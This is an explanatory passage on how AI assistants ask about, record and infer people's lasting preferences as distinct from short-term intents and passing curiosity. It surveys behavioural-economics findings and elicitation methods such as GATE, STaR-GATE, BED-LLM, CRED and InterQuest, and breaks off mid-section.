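# How AI assistants ask about lasting preferences, tell them from passing curiosity, and act on what they infer

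## What makes a preference lasting, and why one request does not show it

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks for people, such as searching, booking, drafting and keeping a calendar. Most are now built on large language models, and many keep notes from one conversation to the next. An assistant that serves the same person for months can use these notes to learn what that person wants in general. But most of its evidence comes from single requests, and a single request usually fits several explanations. If a person asks, "Are there night trains to Vienna?", the assistant can answer in a few lines, but it is much less clear what it should remember.

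Someone who asks about sleeper trains to Vienna may dislike flying and take the train wherever one runs. That is a standing preference, a preference or constraint that holds across many of a person's future tasks. Or the person may want to arrive rested for a cousin's wedding there in May. That is a short-term intent, a want that belongs to a trip, purchase or event and expires when it ends. Or the person may have just watched a documentary about sleeping cars and be asking out of passing curiosity, an interest in a subject that prompts a question or a click but implies no wish for more.

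The assistant should act differently after each of these requests, even though the wording is the same. For the person who avoids flying, it should look at trains first when the conversation turns to Milan in the autumn. For the wedding guest, it should bring up the return journey and drop the subject after May. For the documentary viewer, it should give a good answer and not follow up.

Some mistakes are also easier to notice than others. If the assistant takes a committed train traveller for a wedding guest, she has to repeat herself on the next trip, but she knows about the mistake and can correct it. If it takes the documentary viewer for a committed train traveller, he may see fewer flights to Milan and have no particular reason to suspect why.

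### Duration, scope and endorsement

The word "lasting" covers three properties that can vary independently. Duration is how long a want persists. Scope is the range of tasks, situations and recurring times, such as winter or weekends, in which it applies. Endorsement means that the person, on reflection, approves of a want their behaviour shows.

A preference can last for decades and still apply to very few situations. Someone may take the night train to Vienna every Christmas to see her parents but fly everywhere else. An assistant that stored "prefers night trains" would be right about how long her preference lasts but wrong about where it applies. Even repeated choices can therefore reveal less than they seem to, since ten Christmas bookings are strong evidence about Christmas but rather weak evidence about a work trip in March. A preference can also apply broadly but end soon. A person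 with a broken ankle wants lifts, ground-floor rooms and short transfers in everything he books, and eight weeks later he wants none of them.

Endorsement is harder to see in behaviour. A smoking habit can last for years and run through every part of the day without the smoker approving of it. Stanca, Gui and Gallucci cite work by Gruber and Mullainathan (2005) showing that many smokers, when they are not influenced by a craving, say they would vote to raise taxes on tobacco. From such a smoker's purchases, an assistant would infer a firm standing preference for cigarettes. If it then added a carton to the weekly order, it would be right about what the smoker does but would work against what the smoker would vote for. Saying how one would vote commits a smoker to nothing, and some smokers may be quite content to smoke, but the assistant could not learn from more receipts which kind of smoker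 it was serving.

### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices show. People can say they want something without giving anything up for it, and they may describe the person they would like to be. Choosing does mean giving something up, but choices also reflect price, habit, fatigue and what was available. A person who says she loves night trains but always flies may be flattering herself, or there may be no night train from her city.

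People's choices can conflict with one another, which makes it hard for an assistant to follow the advice to trust what people do over what they say. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people make real choices from a list of 24 films, some for immediate viewing and some for later. The films ranged from "highbrow" ones such as *Schindler's List* to "lowbrow" comedies such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. The economist David Laibson reports in his lecture *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010) that 66% of people chose a lowbrow film for the same night, 37% for the following Wednesday, and 29% for the Wednesday after that.

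A popular account on the website You Are Not So Smart (2010) gives the same two later figures but puts the share choosing highbrow for the first viewing at 44%, which would make the lowbrow share 56%. In both versions, most people wanted something fun now and something weightier later. Read and colleagues also found, as they had predicted, that people who choose several films at once pick a more varied set than people who choose one at a time. A liking for variety could explain why people include *Schindler's List* in the set, but not why they put it off until the later dates.

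Laibson's explanation is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. In his illustration, *Four Weddings* brings an immediate benefit of 7. *Schindler's List* brings 4 immediately and another 4 afterwards, for having seen it. Let the person multiply every benefit that is not immediate by a factor β, here one half. The values are then:

| | *Four Weddings* | *Schindler's List* |
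|---|---|---|
| Choosing for tonight | 7 | 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 |
| Choosing for next week | ½ × 7 = 3.5 | ½ × (4 + 4) = 4 |

The person chooses the comedy for tonight and the drama for next week, although their taste in films is the same in both rows and only the time until viewing differs. An assistant that logged what this person played in the evenings would record a taste for comedies, while one that read their watch-list would record a taste for serious drama, and both would be relying on real choices.

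The pattern also appears outside the laboratory, though only weakly. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) examined four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-mail subscription service, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. Customers paid a flat monthly fee, held three discs at a time and owed no late fees, so the order in which they returned discs was a fair guide to the order in which they watched them. Volunteers rated films on one scale for how much they were "should" films, with long-term value, and on another for how much they were "want" films, with short-term value.

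The same customer kept "should" films longer. Customers were also more likely to return two films in the reverse of their rental order when they had rented the worthier film first, but the increase was only 1.3%, from a baseline of 12%. A tendency that small is detectable in a hundred thousand rentals but nearly useless for judging one customer from one late disc. Milkman and colleagues also found that the difference in holding times shrank as customers gained experience with the service. They took this as evidence against the idea that people had good reasons for keeping the worthier films longer, since experience should not weaken a sensible policy. For an assistant, this means that even the gap between what a person plans and what they do changes over time.

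There is reason to be cautious about always siding with the choice a person made in advance. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (2008), an earlier review by the same three researchers, defines a "want" option as one that gives more benefit at the moment of consumption but less in total afterwards than the "should" option. This definition does not make the "should" option the better choice, because the pleasure of the moment can outweigh everything that comes later. A person who watches a comedy after a bad day at work has not necessarily made a mistake.

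*Now or Later?* (Crawford, 2014), a lecture on present bias by the Oxford economist Vincent Crawford, describes a harder case. Thirteen people with long-term heroin addiction were receiving buprenorphine, a medicine that reduces craving, and researchers asked them how much an extra dose was worth to them. Just after a scheduled dose, they valued an extra dose at $50 if they would get it that day and $35 if they would get it five days later. Two hours before a scheduled dose, they valued it at $75 and $60. All the participants knew they would receive the extra dose when they were already satisfied, so their craving when asked should not have affected how much they valued it.

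According to Crawford, most behavioural economists would take $35 as the true value because a calm person chose it ahead of time. Others object that this gives the person as they are now no say. Crawford also points out that it was economists who decided what counts as "bias". Thirteen people are too few to settle the matter, and Read and colleagues also leave it open, ending their abstract by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want.

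An assistant should record when and in what circumstances a person made a choice, along with the choice itself. For example, it could note "chose the overnight train when planning a month ahead" and "chose the flight when booking at eleven the night before". Merging these notes into a single score for liking trains would discard the circumstances, which would help with the next booking.

### How a brief interest can become a lasting one

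The curious person and the committed traveller may be the same person a year apart. *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006) describes how a learner's interest in a subject deepens. It starts as triggered situational interest, where "situational" means that it depends on something in the surroundings. It may then become maintained situational interest, then emerging individual interest, which the person carries from one situation to another, and finally well-developed individual interest.

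Davis and Francis (2024) describe four phases in *Interest Development (Four-Phase Model of Interest Development)*. Novelty or relevance first captures a person's attention, and repeated exposure and sustained engagement then keep it. In the third phase the interest begins to sustain itself, and by the fourth the person is deeply involved and personally committed. An interest in night trains might start with the documentary and continue because a friend keeps sending photographs of sleeping cars. The person might then start looking up timetables without prompting, and eventually plan holidays around the routes.

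Most triggers probably don't lead to a lasting interest. Linnenbrink-Garcia, Patall and Messersmith (2013) describe triggered interest as often relatively short-lived, though it can lead to maintained interest. What triggers interest also varies from person to person. *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (2026), which restates the theory with a focus on individual differences, lists genetics, personal characteristics, other people and the design of the environment among the influences. The same question about Vienna can therefore reflect strong interest in one person and very little in another who asks about everything.

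The evidence for the full sequence is thinner than its popularity suggests. *Interest development* (2017) states that the model "presently enjoys only limited empirical support", and tests one part of it with primary school science pupils, 187 of them in the first of two studies. According to the paper's subtitle, repeatedly arousing situational interest affects the growth of individual interest. But children in science lessons differ from adults arranging travel, and lessons are meant to create interest, which is not obviously an assistant's job. An interest in a subject also differs from a preference about what to do. For example, a railway enthusiast may still fly to meetings.

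Even on a cautious reading, an assistant cannot tell from a first question whether an interest will last, because the interest may not have taken its later course yet. It makes sense to keep the question as a dated observation rather than a preference, so that the assistant can recognise a fifth question about sleeping cars as part of a series. Systems that sort interests from logs of behaviour depend on such sequences. If repeated exposure helps to maintain an interest, an assistant that mentions night trains every week may also help to produce the enthusiasm it then records. People can form preferences within a single conversation as well.

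### Asking, recording and simulating

If behaviour doesn't make clear what someone wants, the assistant can ask, which is called elicitation. A clarifying question asks for something the request left out, such as "Which date, and do you need a bed or will a seat do?" The answer helps with the current task but may not show what the person wants on other trips. A counterfactual question asks what the person would want if circumstances were different. "If there were a cheap two-hour flight, would you still take the train?" changes the price and speed but keeps the destination, while "Would you want a night train to Milan as well?" changes only the destination. Such questions can help establish a preference's scope, of which a single booking gives almost no evidence. However, they ask about situations the person is not in, and the film experiment gives some reason to expect that people will answer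 as if they were more patient than they are.

The assistant records what it learns or infers about a person in a user profile, which it reuses in later tasks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions personalized memory stores, in both research prototypes and commercial products, as one way for people to tailor an assistant to themselves. A careful profile entry for the Vienna question would include "trains", the date, the occasion if the person mentioned one, and whether the person stated the preference or the assistant guessed it.

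Testing this on people is slow, since a preference that holds for months takes months to observe. Researchers therefore often use a simulated user, a program (frequently another language model) that plays the person in an experiment. They write the preferences in advance and can then check whether the assistant recovered them. But a simulated user scripted to prefer night trains has a settled preference from the start, and it does not choose differently when tired unless the script provides for that.

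### What one answer is worth

Questions take time and can annoy, so an assistant needs some way of deciding when to ask. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from knowing an answer, set against the cost of asking. In symbols, if *a* is the action, *θ* the unknown preference and *u* the benefit to the person, the improvement is

E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *θ*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *θ*)].

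The left-hand term is the average result when the assistant learns the preference before acting. The right-hand term is the best average result it can get by acting on its current guess.

Suppose the assistant must book either the night train or a flight for the Vienna trip, and it puts the chance that the person prefers the train at 70%. Booking the preferred option is worth 100 euros to the person, and booking the other is worth 40. If the assistant books the train without asking, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82 euros. If it asks and gets a true answer, it always books the right option, and the benefit is 100 euros. Asking therefore adds 18 euros, so if the interruption costs the person the equivalent of 5 euros, the assistant should ask. If it were 95% sure, the expected benefit without asking would be 97 euros and asking would add only 3, so it should book the train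 without asking. With these stakes, the break-even point is a one-in-twelve chance of being wrong.

That calculation assumes the answer is correct. Suppose instead that people who are asked in advance correctly predict which option they will prefer only nine times in ten, whichever option that is. Following the answer then yields 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 euros, and the improvement falls from 18 euros to 12. If they are right only seven times in ten, following the answer yields 82 euros, the same as the assistant could get without asking, so the annoyance of being asked leaves a net loss of 5 euros.

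## Interviewing people with hypothetical cases: GATE and its successors

When a question is worth the interruption, the assistant still has to decide what to ask. It could ask the Vienna traveller how she likes to travel in general, whether she likes night trains, or what she would choose for a hypothetical trip. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested all these kinds of questions on people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They named the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE, because a language model generates the questions and chooses each one based on the answers so far. They published a revised version under the same title in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

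Before GATE, people who wanted a model to do something their way usually labelled examples or wrote instructions, and either way they had to think of everything that mattered. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis. That person may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve, and a few labelled articles might not show which. GATE has the model find such gaps and ask about them, as a good interviewer would.

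The aim is to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over people:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the specification, which is everything the person has told the model, and C(s) is the effort they spent producing it, measured for example in words typed. The function f represents the person's own judgments, f̂(s) represents the model's predictions of them, and A is the distance between the two. The weights α and β set how much the person's effort counts relative to accuracy. Li and colleagues capped the time at five minutes and compared the methods' accuracy, rather than optimising this sum directly.

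### From interview to prediction

The interviewer was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers gave it a description of the domain and the transcript so far, and told it to write the most informative question it could. For article recommendations, they also told it to prefer breadth to depth and never to assume that an answer was complete. People replied in a chat window at whatever length they liked, and the questions continued for five minutes.

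The full transcript then served as the specification, with no summary or further training. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 received the transcript and a new case, and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to it. The person judged the same cases independently.

Each interview used one type of question. In some, the person judged invented edge cases, such as an imaginary article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine". In others, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoyed articles about health and wellness. In the rest, they answered open questions, such as what their hobbies were and why they liked them. Li and colleagues had also tried letting people converse freely with the model, but the model repeated itself, or followed up on the latest answer and strayed from the task.

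They tested this in three domains. In the first, people said which of 16 online articles they would like to read, based on the source, title and a short description. In the second, people judged 28 situations in which someone might steal a loaf of bread. In the third, people decided which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. This last task is closer to a test of what people believe than of what they want.

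For comparison, some participants spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. Others, in the article domain only, labelled real articles from a Microsoft collection of 160,000. The system either picked these at random or drew them in turn from 15 clusters to cover different subjects. Of the 388 participants, most of whom joined through the recruitment service Prolific, 241 answered a model's questions, 86 wrote paragraphs and 61 labelled articles.

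The researchers scored each prediction by the probability the model had given to the person's actual answer. If the model gave a 0.8 probability that a person would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The researchers then plotted, minute by minute, how far the score had risen above GPT-4's score with no interview. They used the area under this curve to give methods credit for learning quickly.

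### What five minutes of questions achieved

Results were better with interviews than without them in every domain, though for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with invented edge cases. Open questions did significantly better than the older methods on articles and email addresses, and about as well on stealing bread. In the 2023 version, interviews beat written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons by final accuracy and seven of ten by area under the curve, and yes-or-no questions beat paragraphs every time. Only 19 to 31 people used each method in each domain, so the ranking of question types could easily change if the study were repeated.

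On a seven-point scale of mental effort, people generally rated the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less. Yes-or-no questions and labelling were the easiest. A question that takes so little effort can be worth asking even when less is at stake.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's minds. For each test case, they compared the share of interviewed people who said yes with the share among people who had written paragraphs instead, and found no systematic difference. This suggests that the interviews did not shift the group's answers overall, but the comparison would miss individual shifts that cancelled out.

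The scores come from the 2023 version of GPT-4, which has long been superseded, so they are a poor guide to what an interviewer built today could do. But later researchers have kept the basic design, in which a model asks questions, a person (or a stand-in) answers them, and a test measures what the model learned.

GATE's design also does not separate lasting preferences from passing curiosity. Someone who has just watched a documentary about sleeping cars could truthfully tell the interviewer that they would read an article about them, then say yes to such an article in the test a few minutes later. GATE would correctly count the prediction as a success, but the result would not distinguish this person from a committed train traveller.

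### Training a model to ask

GATE relied entirely on prompting. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model to interview by having it learn from its own best conversations. They started with 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and 110 personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. They split both into training and testing groups and combined requests with personas within each group, which gave 25,500 pairs in total.

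For each pair, GPT-4 was given both the persona and the request and wrote a tailored reply. It served as an oracle, a model given the hidden information to show how well the task could be done. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, was given only the request and then questioned a simulated user that had been given the persona. It held ten conversations of up to three turns each.

Andukuri and colleagues scored each conversation by the probability that the original questioner, before any fine-tuning, assigned to the oracle's reply after that conversation. They kept the highest-scoring of the ten, had the questioner write a reply based on it, and fine-tuned the original model on both the questions and the reply. The fine-tuned model then produced the conversations for the next round.

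After two rounds, GPT-4 judged the trained model's replies more suitable for the persona than the original model's in 72% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. With other simulated users, the figure fell to 65% for one model and at most 62% for another. Leaving the replies out of the training made the results worse, because the model kept asking questions and lost the ability to answer. Training on the oracle's replies did not help either, because they contained personal details that had never come up in the conversation, and the model learned to make such details up.

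It is less clear how much of the 72% came from better questions. In one check, the untrained model wrote replies based on the trained model's conversations and on its own, and GPT-4 compared the two. The trained model's conversations led to the better reply 57% of the time after two rounds, and 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues explain this by saying that the untrained model had never learned to use a conversation. That is plausible, but it implies that much of the improvement came from learning to use the answers.

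The oracle's replies are also a somewhat questionable standard for good replies. One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist in the Andes who sails to calm herself and receives enigmatic letters from a stranger. When advising her on a job interview, the oracle compared unexpected questions to the letters and recommended a routine that would relax her as sailing does. This is over-personalization, the use of true personal information where it is irrelevant, repetitive, outdated or unwelcome. A questioner trained to make such replies more probable may learn to ask for details the task does not need.

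Dou and Liu (2026), in *TO-GATE*, kept both the best and the worst of the ten conversations. They trained the model to make the best one more probable relative to the worst, and weighted the final reply separately. With Mistral 7B as questioner, this raised the win rate over the untrained model to 83.15%, compared with 73.83% for their version of STaR-GATE.

They also ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the replies shown to GPT-4, and averaged the two results. TO-GATE scored 89.90% in one order and 76.33% in the other, while STaR-GATE scored 82.00% and 65.67%. The order changed the scores more than the training method did. Averaging deals with that bias, but the scores still depend on a language model's judgment of what Zara would like.

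In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Tennenholtz and colleagues at Google (2025) trained a model to ask questions by starting with a full profile of a person's tastes and removing information from it. They borrowed the idea from image generators that learn by adding noise to pictures and then removing it. A language model wrote the profiles, which covered film tastes, from people's rating histories in the MovieLens dataset. Another model ordered the entries from general to specific and wrote a question to elicit each one.

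The system then deleted the answers one at a time, starting with the most specific. In the published example, it deletes an interest in animated musicals first, then favourite directors, then taste in humour, and finally genres. Each deletion produces a training example that pairs the remaining profile with the question that would recover the deleted answer. A model trained on these examples learns to reverse the process, starting from an empty profile. It asks about genre and era early on, and about special effects and atmosphere towards the end.

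In the test, the questioner could ask a simulated user up to ten questions. The researchers then compared the profile it built with the real one using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The team had trained the simulated user on the same kind of generated questions, so the two models may be unusually well matched. Training also improved the questioner when an untrained Gemini model played the user.

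A model can match the wording of a profile without predicting what the person will want to watch. The method also teaches the model to recover what the profile contains, and a profile that records "likes war films" may not record whether the liking lasted more than a few months. Li and colleagues had tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for their participants, and found that it simulated people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions. Simulated users are therefore more credible for film tastes than for some other preferences, provided the real person's tastes are as settled as those in the profile.

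### Which question separates the explanations

STaR-GATE, TO-GATE and the Google method all use examples to train a model to ask questions. Another approach is to calculate, before asking, how much each possible question is likely to reveal. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang et al., 2025) does this by simulating the answers a person might give, and tests the method on opinion polls and student assessment. The standard measure of how much a question is likely to reveal is expected information gain, which *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models.

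The measure rests on entropy, written H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. For a yes-or-no answer in which yes has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Let *θ* be the unknown preference, *x* a question and *y* the answer. The expected information gain of the question is then

EIG(*x*) = H[p(*θ*)] − E over *y* of H[p(*θ* | *y*, *x*)]

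This is the uncertainty about the preference now, minus the uncertainty that will remain, on average, after the answer. The same quantity can be written the other way round:

EIG(*x*) = H[p(*y* | *x*)] − E over *θ* of H[p(*y* | *θ*, *x*)]

In this form, it is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant already knew the preference. A good question has an answer the assistant cannot predict now but could predict if it knew the person's preference.

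In an invented example, an assistant knows that someone has chosen the night train to Vienna and considers two explanations equally likely: the person has a lasting preference for night trains, or likes this one only because the fare is low. The assistant can ask whether the person likes night trains, or whether they would still take this one if the flight cost the same. A third question, about coffee at breakfast, serves as a contrast.

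| Question | Chance of yes, standing preference | Chance of yes, low fare only | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the explanation were known | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you like night trains?" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| "Would you still take it if the flight cost the same?" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "Would you like coffee at breakfast?" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

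The obvious question is of little use because almost everyone who has just chosen a night train will say they like night trains. A yes therefore raises the probability of a standing preference only from 50% to 53%. A yes to the counterfactual question raises it to 82%, and a no lowers it to 11%. The coffee question has the least predictable answer, but that answer gives no information about train preferences.

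A method that looked only for unpredictable answers would ask about coffee. Choudhury and colleagues make the same point with the example of asking someone about ice cream when the goal is to learn their taste in films. They argue that several earlier methods for language models could make this mistake because they assumed that knowing the preference would settle the answer to every question. Under that assumption, the second term of the formula is always zero, so questions are scored only by how unpredictable their answers are.

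Information gain differs from the value of information in euros. On this trip, the train is the better choice under both explanations, so the answer would not change the booking and the earlier formula values it at zero euros. The 0.40 bits are useful only when the assistant books something else, such as the trip to Milan. To count that benefit, a method has to include later tasks in its calculation.

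The illustration has two explanations with known probabilities, whereas a real assistant has neither. Choudhury and colleagues get both from the language model, in a loop:

1. The model lists hypotheses about the person, checks each against all the earlier answers, and discards any that do not fit. The rest get equal weight.
2. It proposes a set of varied multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question and each hypothesis, it estimates how probable each answer would be. The system computes the expected information gain from these estimates.
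4. The system asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the answer to the history and starts again.

They tested the procedure mainly on the game of Twenty Questions, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things to guess, and six language models. Compared with simply prompting a model to ask good questions, it raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average. With GPT-4o, the percentages of correct guesses were as follows:

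| How the system chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model picked the candidate it judged most informative | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| The question that split the hypotheses most evenly | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Highest expected information gain | 93 | 86 | 64 |

GATE's interviewer worked much as in the top row, since it was simply prompted to write the most informative question. The second row suggests that a model is not especially good at picking that question, even when given the same candidates. Checking the hypotheses against earlier answers mattered at least as much. Without that step, GPT-4o guessed only 25 of the 100 animals, because it kept considering hypotheses that the answers had ruled out.

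A second test used film taste, which is harder to pin down than an animal. A simulated user received one of 200 written taste profiles, and the system could ask it five multiple-choice questions. The system then recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the profile. Choosing questions by expected information gain produced better recommendations than prompting, though prompting did comparatively better here than in the guessing game. Choosing questions only for how unpredictable their answers were did no better than prompting. The advantage of expected information gain was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model, which is closer to the situation with a real person.

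### Changing the circumstances

In the night-train illustration, changing the fare produced the useful question. An assistant that compared only the options available for this trip would never find that question, because both explanations lead to the same choice. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of change for robots. It belongs to a separate line of research, in which a robot shows a person two ways of doing a task and asks which is better.

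CRED describes every route by its features, such as its length and how much of it crosses grass or asphalt. A preference is a list of weights, one for each feature, and a route's score R is the sum of its features multiplied by the weights. The robot does not know the weights, so it keeps a range of possible ones and revises their probabilities after each answer. It also allows for mistakes. If routes A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the chance that the person picks A is

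e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

so a clearly better route nearly always wins, and two equally good ones are a coin toss.

To choose a question, CRED samples many possible sets of weights and keeps a few that differ widely. For each set, it works out the best route for a person with exactly those preferences. It then computes the expected information gain of every pair of routes and shows the person the pair that best distinguishes between the possible preferences. This search runs inside a second one, which alters the surroundings, for example by turning a stretch of grass into gravel, until it finds an imaginary setting where comparing the routes reveals more about the person's preferences. In the night train example, the equivalent change would be to make the flight as cheap as the train.

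In simulation, Tung and colleagues gave ten artificial users different preferences and measured the correlation between the true scores and the learned ones. It reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for a delivery route. Removing either the sampled preferences or the altered surroundings slowed learning or worsened the result. A rival method that generated routes from the robot's average belief levelled off at around 60% accuracy and stopped producing informative questions after about eight. An assistant could get stuck in a similar way if it decided that someone likes night trains and then asked only which one.

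Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task. For the coffee task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, against 0.75 and 0.51 with two other methods, though the difference between CRED and the better of these was not statistically significant. For the delivery route, the median correlation was 0.78 with CRED, against 0.57 and 0.38, and both differences were significant. People also rated CRED's pairs as easier to choose between.

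However, the researchers had told the participants to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the robot off asphalt. This let them measure accuracy exactly, but it meant they were testing whether six comparisons could recover a preference that someone had just been given. People's own preferences may be vaguer. An assistant that books travel also cannot list in advance all the features that might matter to a person. BED-LLM avoids the need for a fixed list by writing its hypotheses in ordinary language, but it relies on the language model's estimates of how people would answer.

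### Answers about cases and later conduct

All these methods treat what people say about a hypothetical case as evidence of what they want, but those statements are sometimes poor evidence, and people can contradict them within minutes. One participant in the GATE experiments wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". In that domain, participants' written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. Li and colleagues say this could be noise, but they also suggest that people may not clearly understand their own preferences, especially on technical matters. Concrete cases may help, since this participant's response to an actual address showed that the stated rule was wrong.

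Even so, the GATE test only compared hypothetical judgments with each other. People said which articles they would like to read, but nobody recorded what they read the following week. They also made these judgments straight after the interview, while their answers were fresh and their mood was the same. STaR-GATE, TO-GATE, the Google method and BED-LLM used simulated users. None of these studies followed up with the same people weeks later, as researchers who conducted two-hour interviews have done.

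The gap matters most for counterfactual questions such as "Would you still take it if the flight cost the same?", because people may answer them more high-mindedly than they act, as the film experiment suggested. Suppose, again as an illustration, that six in ten people who like only the low fare still say yes, because they think of themselves as people who take trains. The expected gain then falls from 0.40 bits to about 0.09. An assistant that still assumed only two in ten of them would say yes couldn't detect its mistake from the answer. After a yes, it would put the chance of a standing preference at 82%, when it should be 60%.

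## Asking whether a preference extends beyond the present task: InterQuest

GATE and its successors question people before there is a task. A working assistant more often learns about someone during a task, when it can see what they want now but not whether they will want it next time. *InterQuest* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search assistant that asks people directly whether a preference will last. The tool, also called InterQuest and developed mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is a browser extension that runs on the language model GPT-4o. A person types a request, such as one for a mechanical keyboard that feels good, and the extension gathers information from web pages into a table.

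InterQuest has to work out which information belongs in the table. In the team's preliminary study, one participant looking at yogurt wanted to know about ingredients, production and hygiene, while another wanted to know about delivery speed, packaging and value for money. The preferences InterQuest learns therefore take the form "cares about hygiene" rather than "prefers this yogurt". A person can care about a dozen kinds of information without giving anything up.

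### From one search to a persistent attribute

The design imitates what people did in that preliminary study. In each of nine pairs of strangers, one partner listed what they wanted to know about six items, and the other, thinking aloud, guessed what the first would want to know about six more. The guessers typically inferred a general preference and then applied it to the next item. For example, one learned that their partner cared about the return policy for headphones and pillows, and inferred an interest in flexible returns on all purchases.

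All nine guessers inferred some preferences that covered a whole domain, such as all restaurants, and some that covered things that share a property, such as products that touch the skin. These groupings overlap, so InterQuest describes scope in ordinary words instead of choosing from a fixed tree of categories.

The user profile has two levels. The lower level records each search with its date and the kinds of information that did and did not interest the person. The upper level holds attributes meant to persist across tasks. Each attribute has a content ("cares about user reviews") and a scope ("all products"), each with its own confidence score. The profile also records the observations behind them and whether the person has confirmed them.

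After each search, GPT-4o compares the new observations with related earlier ones and proposes attributes that would explain them. In an example from the system's instructions, a person has looked at a laptop's processor, the sound quality of headphones and how long a thermos cup keeps drinks hot. The model infers that they care about functional details (the content) in "functional products" (the scope), with confidence 0.9 in the content and 0.8 in the scope. If a later search fits an attribute, its confidence rises. If the search doesn't fit, the model considers changing the content or the scope.

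The instructions encourage generalisation rather strongly. They call for repeated patterns, but in one of their examples a single tour of Osaka with a Chinese-speaking guide produces an attribute covering all tours outside China. They also require every scope to be broader than the items observed, so a scope can be "daily necessities" but not "thermos cups". In one later error, the system recorded that a participant cared about the capacity of daily necessities, when the participant cared about it only for thermos cups. When a new search falls outside an attribute's scope and no suitable category covers both, the model must make the scope global.

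### Choosing what to ask about

InterQuest considers only attributes that apply to the current search. It multiplies the two confidence scores to get *p*, the probability that the attribute is valid:

*p* = C(scope) × C(content)

It then asks about the attribute with the highest entropy, which is the one whose *p* is closest to one half.

Suppose the person in the example above, who had also looked at tissues, now searches for an electric shaver, and all four attributes in the instructions' example apply to it. Their published confidence scores give these results:

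| Attribute and scope | Content | Scope | *p* | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reviews, all products | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Functional details, functional products | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Size, all daily necessities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Comfort, skin-friendly products | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

InterQuest would ask about size rather than comfort, although comfort has the lowest confidence. Mei and colleagues expect people to reject very doubtful attributes anyway, so asking about them would change little.

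This rule uses only the uncertainty before the answer, which is the first half of the formula for expected information gain. As a result, a question to which almost everyone says yes can rank highest.

GPT-4o also produces the confidence scores. The content score averages the share of searches that fit the attribute, the strength of the evidence and how specific the attribute is. The scope score averages the share of searches covered and whether they form a consistent category. Counting searches gives the scores some basis, but GPT-4o judges which searches to include.

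Evidence suggests that models are only moderately good at such judgments. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, had them write personalised text, and asked them to audit their own claims. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83 at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of InterQuest's model, classed 20% of its claims as unsupported, while an independent judge classed 45% as unsupported. If InterQuest's scores are inflated in the same way, some doubtful attributes will look too certain to ask about.

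### Three kinds of uncertainty

InterQuest starts with no information about the person, a problem Mei and colleagues call cold-start uncertainty. Their sample exploratory question is "What attributes do you prioritize when purchasing a product?" In practice, InterQuest opens with a short survey about particular items. For laptops, it offers 12 kinds of information, from processor model to after-sales service. The model uses the answers as its first observations and infers the first attributes from them. InterQuest returns to exploratory questions whenever fewer than two attributes apply to a search.

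Content uncertainty is doubt about whether the person has the inferred preference. The sample question is "You care about the sugar content in yogurt, is it because you're into fitness?" A yes supports an interest in fitness, which would also apply to other foods, while a no removes that inference but leaves the record that the person looked at sugar. Asking for the reason is useful because someone who buys yogurt for a diabetic father may not care about sugar in anything else, but this question is leading because it offers fitness as the answer.

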